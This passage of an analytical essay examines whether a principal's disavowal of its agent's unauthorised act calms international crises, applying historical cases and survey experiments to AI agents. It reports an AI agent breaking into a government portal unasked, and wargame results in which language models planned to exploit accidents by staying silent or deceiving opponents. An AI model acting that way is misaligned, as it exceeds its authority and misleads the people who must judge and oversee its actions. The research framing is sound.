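A later incident between the same two countries is closer to the case of an AI agent. During their brief war in May 2025, an Indian air marshal denied that India had hit the Kirana Hills, a Pakistani military area that many people associate with nuclear weapons. A year later, India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian drone had accidentally struck one of the hills, according to the Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor*. The drone had been searching for a radar to attack, did not find one before its flying time ran out, and hit the hill.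 His explanation is plausible, but it contradicted India's earlier denial and came too late to calm anyone during the fighting.

### Which comparisons carry weight?

| | Mukden | *Panay* | U-2 | Indian missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the disavowal true? | Yes, as far as the cabinet's orders were concerned | Uncertain | No | Probably, though the first explanation was incomplete |
| First official explanation to the other side | Within days | After two days | After two days, and false | After two days |
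| Control over the agent | Very little | Mostly restored | Full | Apparently restored the same evening |
| Price paid | Almost none | An apology, compensation and a recalled commander | An end to the flights, but no apology | Three dismissals |
| Other side's wish to avoid conflict | Strong in Washington | Strong | Disputed | Fairly strong |
| Result | The conquest continued | The two governments settled | The summit collapsed | Pakistan protested but did not retaliate |

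These cases provide very little evidence on whether a faster explanation works better. In the *Panay*, U-2 and missile cases, the first statement came after two days, yet the outcomes were quite different. The cases do suggest that a quick statement can be worse than a slow one if it is false. A quicker message from India would still have been valuable, because Pakistan was deciding within minutes how to respond.

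Mukden provides the best evidence about control. Stimson heard assurances from the same government in September and October, and it was mainly the army's behaviour that changed in between. Comparing one person's responses three weeks apart avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between crises.

Mukden in 1931 and the *Panay* in 1937 make a much weaker comparison, although they involved the same two governments and Japan paid only for the *Panay*. Japan gave up nothing it wanted by apologising for the *Panay* attack, which was over in an afternoon, whereas making amends for Mukden would have meant giving up a conquest that was popular at home. The United States was also the victim of the *Panay* attack, but only a concerned outsider at Mukden.

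The evidence on honesty is mixed. The doubtful disavowal of 1937 succeeded. The false one of 1960 failed, but Khrushchev still planned to go to Paris after he had exposed the American cover story about a weather flight, and the summit broke down only after Eisenhower told the truth. The dispute over Berlin could explain the collapse just as well. The clearest argument for honesty in these cases is that Khrushchev later dismissed the United States' story about the RB-47, even though it was a better one.

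The other side's wish to avoid conflict probably matters most, but it is the hardest factor to measure. If historians infer from Pakistan's failure to retaliate that it wanted to avoid a war, they cannot then use that wish to explain why it did not retaliate. The House vote of 1938 is better evidence, because it reflects American opinion separately from the response to the *Panay*.

Most incidents between states do not lead to war, whether or not anybody apologises, so restraint after a disavowal does not show that the disavowal caused it. These four cases are also famous, so they would leave out any incident that a private disavowal kept from becoming known.

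With these reservations, disavowals seem to help mainly when the other side already wants to hold back and needs a reason to give its own public. Japan gave Washington such a reason in 1937. There is little evidence in these cases that a disavowal changed the mind of a government determined to respond.

### Five ways a disavowal can fail

| How it fails | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
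| The other side does not believe it | Moscow rejected the American statement of 7 May 1960 | Saying nothing until the facts were clear, and never using the cover story |
| The other side believes it, but the principal cannot stop the agent | Stimson lost confidence after the bombing of Chinchow | Halting the army before promising a withdrawal |
| The other side believes it, but punishes the principal for negligence | Australia accepted that OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal unasked, but opened an inquiry | An earlier warning and better safeguards |
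| The other side wants a pretext | The Kwantung Army blamed Chinese soldiers for its own explosion | Evidence from somebody neutral |
| The other side responds before the explanation arrives | Pakistan reportedly prepared to fire back within minutes of the Indian launch | An immediate call on the hotline |

A statement that makes one of these failures less likely can make another more likely. The more a government stresses that its agent acted alone, the more it looks as if it has lost control, as Khrushchev pointed out in 1960. If it stresses how quickly it stopped the agent, people will ask why it didn't act sooner. It is safer to show that the agent can no longer do the same thing, because then nobody has to believe a claim about intentions.

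Punishing a principal for negligence can benefit the world by encouraging better safeguards. But the principal may retaliate if it considers the punishment excessive.

A pretext is the hardest of the five to deal with. China had nothing to disavow at Mukden, since its soldiers had not caused the explosion, and the Japanese army, which accused them, controlled the evidence. AI agents could make such frauds easier. A government looking for a pretext could stage a break-in on its own server, using an agent that appears to belong to its rival, and then dismiss the rival's honest denial. Neutral investigators might eventually expose the fraud, but the League's investigators did not report on Manchuria until a year after the attack, when the Japanese army held the territory.

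Even a convincing disavowal cannot prevent a response that has already happened. In 2022 India and Pakistan had an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Even under a perfect agreement, India might not have called Pakistan within the seven minutes the missile was in the air. Pakistan had time to notice that something was wrong because people were deciding how to respond. A network that automatically counterattacks the source of an intrusion leaves no such time, so a government that wants to be able to accept an explanation has to delay its response long enough to hear one.

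## Do decision-makers accept that the AI acted on its own?

Past crises cannot show whether a government would treat an AI agent's mistake differently from an officer's, because no two crises differ only in who made the mistake. Researchers can isolate that difference in experiments by describing an invented crisis to a group of people, changing one detail for a randomly chosen half, and comparing the answers.

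*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on US national security experts. In one scenario, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when it involved only human operators.

The deaths were accidental in both cases, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the experts suspected someone had ordered them. They may have accepted that a machine had failed and still wanted to punish its owner more harshly than they would the employer of a careless soldier. If so, blaming the AI may hurt a principal, even though denying that anyone gave an order may help.

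The experts were harsher when the rival used AI, but they were less willing to take military action when AI, instead of people, had analysed their own side's intelligence. If the trade ministry had traced the login with an automated tool, its minister might want a human analyst to confirm the result before the ministry acted, which would give the market-research company more time to explain.

These experts were judging a weapon that had killed soldiers, and the study was published before companies commonly ran AI agents. They might react much more mildly to an agent that copied some permit records. People may also choose retaliation more readily in a survey than in office, where they would face the consequences.

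### Why might people forgive a machine less?

Several explanations fit the result, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Possible reason | What the rival could do about it |
|---|---|
| Somebody chose to deploy an unsafe weapon | Show that it tested the weapon properly |
| Every copy of the weapon may have the same fault | Take all of them out of service |
| Nobody suffers for the mistake, because a court martial cannot punish software | Discipline the people who approved the weapon |
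| "The AI did it" is a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack | Let outsiders examine the logs |

The worry about shared faults applies especially to AI. Researchers could test it by telling half the experts that the rival had grounded every weapon of that type. If those experts forgave an AI error as readily as a human one, fear of a repeat would explain most of the difference.

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) describes experiments by Scott Williamson on proxies, which are armed groups that a state supports. People blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but they wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy at least as much as against a sponsoring state. An angry public can demand an airstrike on a militia but not on an AI agent, so its anger may fall on the agent's principal, even if people blame the principal less.

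### Can a denial help if the evidence contradicts it?

Although the experts' reaction suggests that an honest explanation may not be enough, other experiments suggest that a false denial can work surprisingly well. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) asked Americans about a fictional attack in the Persian Gulf that sank two US oil tankers. Every participant read evidence of who did it. Half then read that the accused government denied involvement, and half that it claimed responsibility.

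Participants rated their support for condemning the attacker, imposing sanctions, launching airstrikes and going to war. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

| Participants | Accused country | Evidence | How much lower the score was after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 954 | Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | 13.7 points |
| 477 | Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | 20.4 points |
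| 492 | Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and journalists all pointed to Iran | 3.0 points |

In the first experiment, denials lowered average support for an airstrike by 22% and for war by 19%. They worked better when they came from Qatar, probably because Americans found denials from a friendlier country more plausible. When the evidence was overwhelming, the effect nearly disappeared and fell short of the standard that Bloch and McManus had set in advance.

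A denial may help in two ways even when people see through it. First, a government that openly claims an attack dares the victim to respond, so the victim looks weak if it does nothing. A denial avoids the dare, which lets the victim ignore the attack with less damage to its reputation. Second, an open claim is more insulting, and people who feel humiliated want revenge.

The third explanation is that some people believe the denial, or at least begin to doubt the evidence. This was the most important explanation in the first two experiments, where doubt about who was responsible accounted for an estimated 32% of the effect for Iran and 60% for Qatar, compared with 22% and 23% respectively for reputation and 10% in both cases for insult.

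These percentages are much less certain than the overall effects. Bloch and McManus randomly assigned who read a denial, but could not assign who felt insulted or uncertain. They also asked about retaliation first, so people who had just rejected an airstrike may have said they were unsure who was guilty to sound consistent.

The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* includes a stricter analysis in which the three explanations can influence one another. Insult then no longer has a statistically clear effect in the Qatar experiment, and reputation no longer has one in the third experiment. Only doubt still has a clear effect in all three experiments. The studies are therefore good evidence that an implausible denial can reduce public demand for retaliation, but weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody believes it.

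An earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon found no such benefit. They asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base. Support for an airstrike or war did not differ significantly between people told that Russia had claimed responsibility and people told that it had denied it. Perhaps Americans distrust Russia too much for its denials to matter, but the two studies also used different attacks and questions.

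### Would this work for an AI agent?

A company or government that disavows its agent's act is saying, "It was ours, but we did not order it." Bloch and McManus did not test this response, which neither denies involvement nor proudly claims responsibility. They expect partial denials to reduce escalation less than total ones, because partial denials often imply guilt.

Once the company admits that the agent was its own, the ministry knows whom to punish and, it seems, can doubt only whether anyone ordered the login. The admission is more likely to discourage punishment through its effects on reputation and insult. A minister who tells parliament that a faulty program got into a server can choose not to respond and look less weak than one who ignores an open challenge. An apology might also reduce the insult more than a denial would.

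Bloch and McManus expect these two explanations to matter at least as much to political leaders as to the public, because leaders care about their country's reputation and tend to identify closely with it. Denials should create less doubt among leaders, who have better intelligence. Because doubt was the best-supported explanation, denials may calm leaders less than they calm the public.

Flatly denying an AI agent's act would stop the company from warning the ministry about the stolen password or opening its own records. A denial may be tempting because most people cannot judge server logs for themselves, but it might be exposed, as the American cover story about a weather plane was in 1960. The experiments measured only first reactions, so they left out the later damage from a lie.

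The victim's government can also influence the public. Bloch and McManus cite a 2023 experiment by Hedgecock and Sukin in which the government's stated certainty about who was responsible had a large effect on support for retaliation. A ministry that wants time to investigate should therefore not say it is certain that the company's home government was behind the login.

### Why deniable attacks may bring more retaliation, but milder

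Sukin and Hedgecock ran experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, who are closer to military decision-makers than the general public is but have not yet commanded anyone in a crisis. The experiments compared attacks that are easier to deny, because they involve proxies or cyber operations, with attacks that are harder to deny. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after the more deniable attacks, but they preferred less severe responses.

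More cadets can favour some form of retaliation after a deniable attack than after an open one, even if fewer favour bombing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 cadets want to retaliate after an open attack, and most of them choose airstrikes. After a deniable attack, 55 want to retaliate, but most choose a limited cyberattack.

Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are easy to carry out, so a victim that lets them pass can expect more. Retaliating only against the proxy does its sponsor little harm, which gives the victim a reason to respond more strongly. But a very severe response to an attack the sponsor denies could look disproportionate at home and abroad.

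Like the proxies that states use, AI agents are cheap, and a principal can claim that they acted against its wishes. The ministry might therefore be more willing to block the company's agents or impose a fine than it would be after an open attack, but less willing to break off the trade talks. The analogy is limited, because a proxy such as a militia has its own leaders and goals, whereas the company chose its agent's task and access.

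The cadet result appears to conflict with *Denying the Obvious*, where denials lowered support for every response in the first two experiments. But the tanker scenario varied only the government's statement, with naval ships carrying out the attack in every version, while the cadet study varied the kind of attacker or weapon. People may dislike the use of proxies and cyberattacks and still become less angry when the government behind such an attack denies it.

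### How do AI models handle accidental escalation?

AI systems increasingly advise the people who handle crises, so they may come to help judge whether another country's disavowal is true. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself.

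On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the software could replace it with one up to three steps more severe. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. A single step could turn a threat to use nuclear weapons against the opponent's forces into actual use. Only the model whose action changed was told that it was an accident.

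Accidents happened in 86% of the games. This figure depends on the games' rules and length, so it does not predict the rate of real accidents. With a 10% chance of an accident from each risky action, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident.

The affected model could explain the accident in a public statement, but some models planned to exploit it instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini similarly planned to use the impression that it was more reckless than it was. In another game, Claude noted that its opponent did not know about an accident and might mistake it for part of a deliberate strategy. This could provide cover for Claude's next move.

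Payne's main results do not report how often models explained their accidents or how often opponents believed them. The quotations therefore show that models can see an advantage in staying silent, not that they usually do.

In two games, GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the software raised both to the maximum. Both accidents came on the last turn, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain them. Payne emphasises that GPT-5.2 did not choose these wars, yet writes in some of the paper's footnotes that it "chose Strategic Nuclear War". Even an observer who knows that an act was an accident can easily describe it as a decision.

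### Was the game fair to honest players?

Several of the rules made it hard for a model to disavow an accident. If a model has an accident in turn 6, its opponent sees the action but has to choose its turn 7 move before it can read an explanation. The opponent can't take the explanation into account until turn 8, and by then it may have retaliated.

The software also kept a record of each side's announcements and actions. If an action at the nuclear level went far beyond what a model had announced, the software marked it as a major escalation and reminded the opponent of it for at least ten turns, under the heading of past deceptions. An accident could trigger this label as easily as a lie, so the opponent would have to believe the explanation even though the record listed the accident as a deception.

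The models also had little reason to be honest, because one side's gain was the other's loss and more severe actions tended to win territory. A model that admitted an accident might give up an advantage. The company and the ministry, by contrast, both gain if the leaked password is changed and the trade talks continue.

The models could show contrition by choosing any of eight options that involved giving something up, including symbolic concessions, small withdrawals and a proposal for a ceasefire, but none ever did. The most accommodating action they chose was returning all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. If real decision-makers behaved like this, a principal could not expect the other side to respond to an apology with a concession. But the prompts warned several of the models that backing down would lead to disaster, so the scenarios may have strongly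 influenced the result.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to firmly establish every finding, that the scenarios cover only some kinds of crisis and that newer models may behave differently. He also discusses the criticism that he prompted the models to imitate the Cold War by giving them leaders and arsenals modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. He replies that three models given the same roles behaved very differently. This shows that the roles did not determine everything, but the models might still react to accidents differently in another setting.

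The models are also a poor guide to what people would do. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts responded to the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. An official who asks such a model whether a disavowal is credible should at least ask several times in different words.

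### What do the scenario arguments add?

Other researchers reason from scenarios instead of testing people or models. Their work provides no measurements, but it covers dangers that nobody could ethically create in an experiment.

In one common scenario, a military network carries both ordinary messages and orders for nuclear weapons. Suppose an army's cyber agent follows an attacker into another country's network of this kind and disables part of it. That country's government may fear that this is the first step of a nuclear attack and that it has only minutes to use its weapons before losing them. A truthful statement that the agent was chasing a hacker would not restore the lost communications. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how closely ordinary and nuclear systems are connected, which governments keep secret.

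According to Payne, James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) argues that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make the other side's behaviour harder to interpret, which would weaken the careful signals that nuclear stability depends on. If neither government understands why its own system acted, each will struggle to explain the action to the other.

The opposite argument is that AI could make crises easier to end. A leader who wants to back down can blame the software, and the other side can accept that explanation without accusing anyone of lying. The finding that experts were less forgiving of AI weapons is evidence against this argument, but it is not decisive. Those experts were judging what response an accident deserved, whereas a leader who already wants a way out may welcome any excuse.

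Governments may also undermine the excuse in advance. According to Payne, recent survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control over whether to carry them out. A government that advertises this lack of control to frighten a rival will find it harder to say afterwards that it is sorry its system got out of control, because the rival could reasonably answer that the government had accepted that risk.

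### What have the experiments left out?

None of these experiments tested whether decision-makers respond differently to an AI agent's act when the principal disavows it than when the principal denies it, boasts about it or stays silent. They also did not test whether opening the logs, paying compensation or publishing the agent's limits beforehand changes the response. The arguments for these measures therefore rest on theory, evidence about human agents and a few real incidents that differed in many other ways.

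In a useful experiment, all participants could read that a foreign company's agent had copied permit records from the ministry's server and that the company said nobody had ordered the copying. Some participants, chosen at random, would also read that an investigator approved by both sides had examined the company's records and found no order. Others would read that the company had told the ministry two months earlier that its agents could read only public pages.

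The earlier warning could convince participants that the login was outside the agent's authority, but it could also make the company look careless for failing to enforce a limit it had announced. The investigator's report might make participants less suspicious but no less worried about the next login. The researchers should therefore ask participants separate questions about whether somebody ordered the act, whether the company should pay and whether the ministry should retaliate.

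If answers varied as much as those in the first tanker experiment, such a study would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points out of 100. With four groups, that is more than 1,400 people. Recruiting that many is easy among the general public but very hard among serving officials, whose answers matter more.

Researchers could also run crisis exercises in which officials respond over several hours as new evidence arrives. These would involve too few people for precise estimates, but they could show whether officials wait for an explanation and which records they ask to see first.
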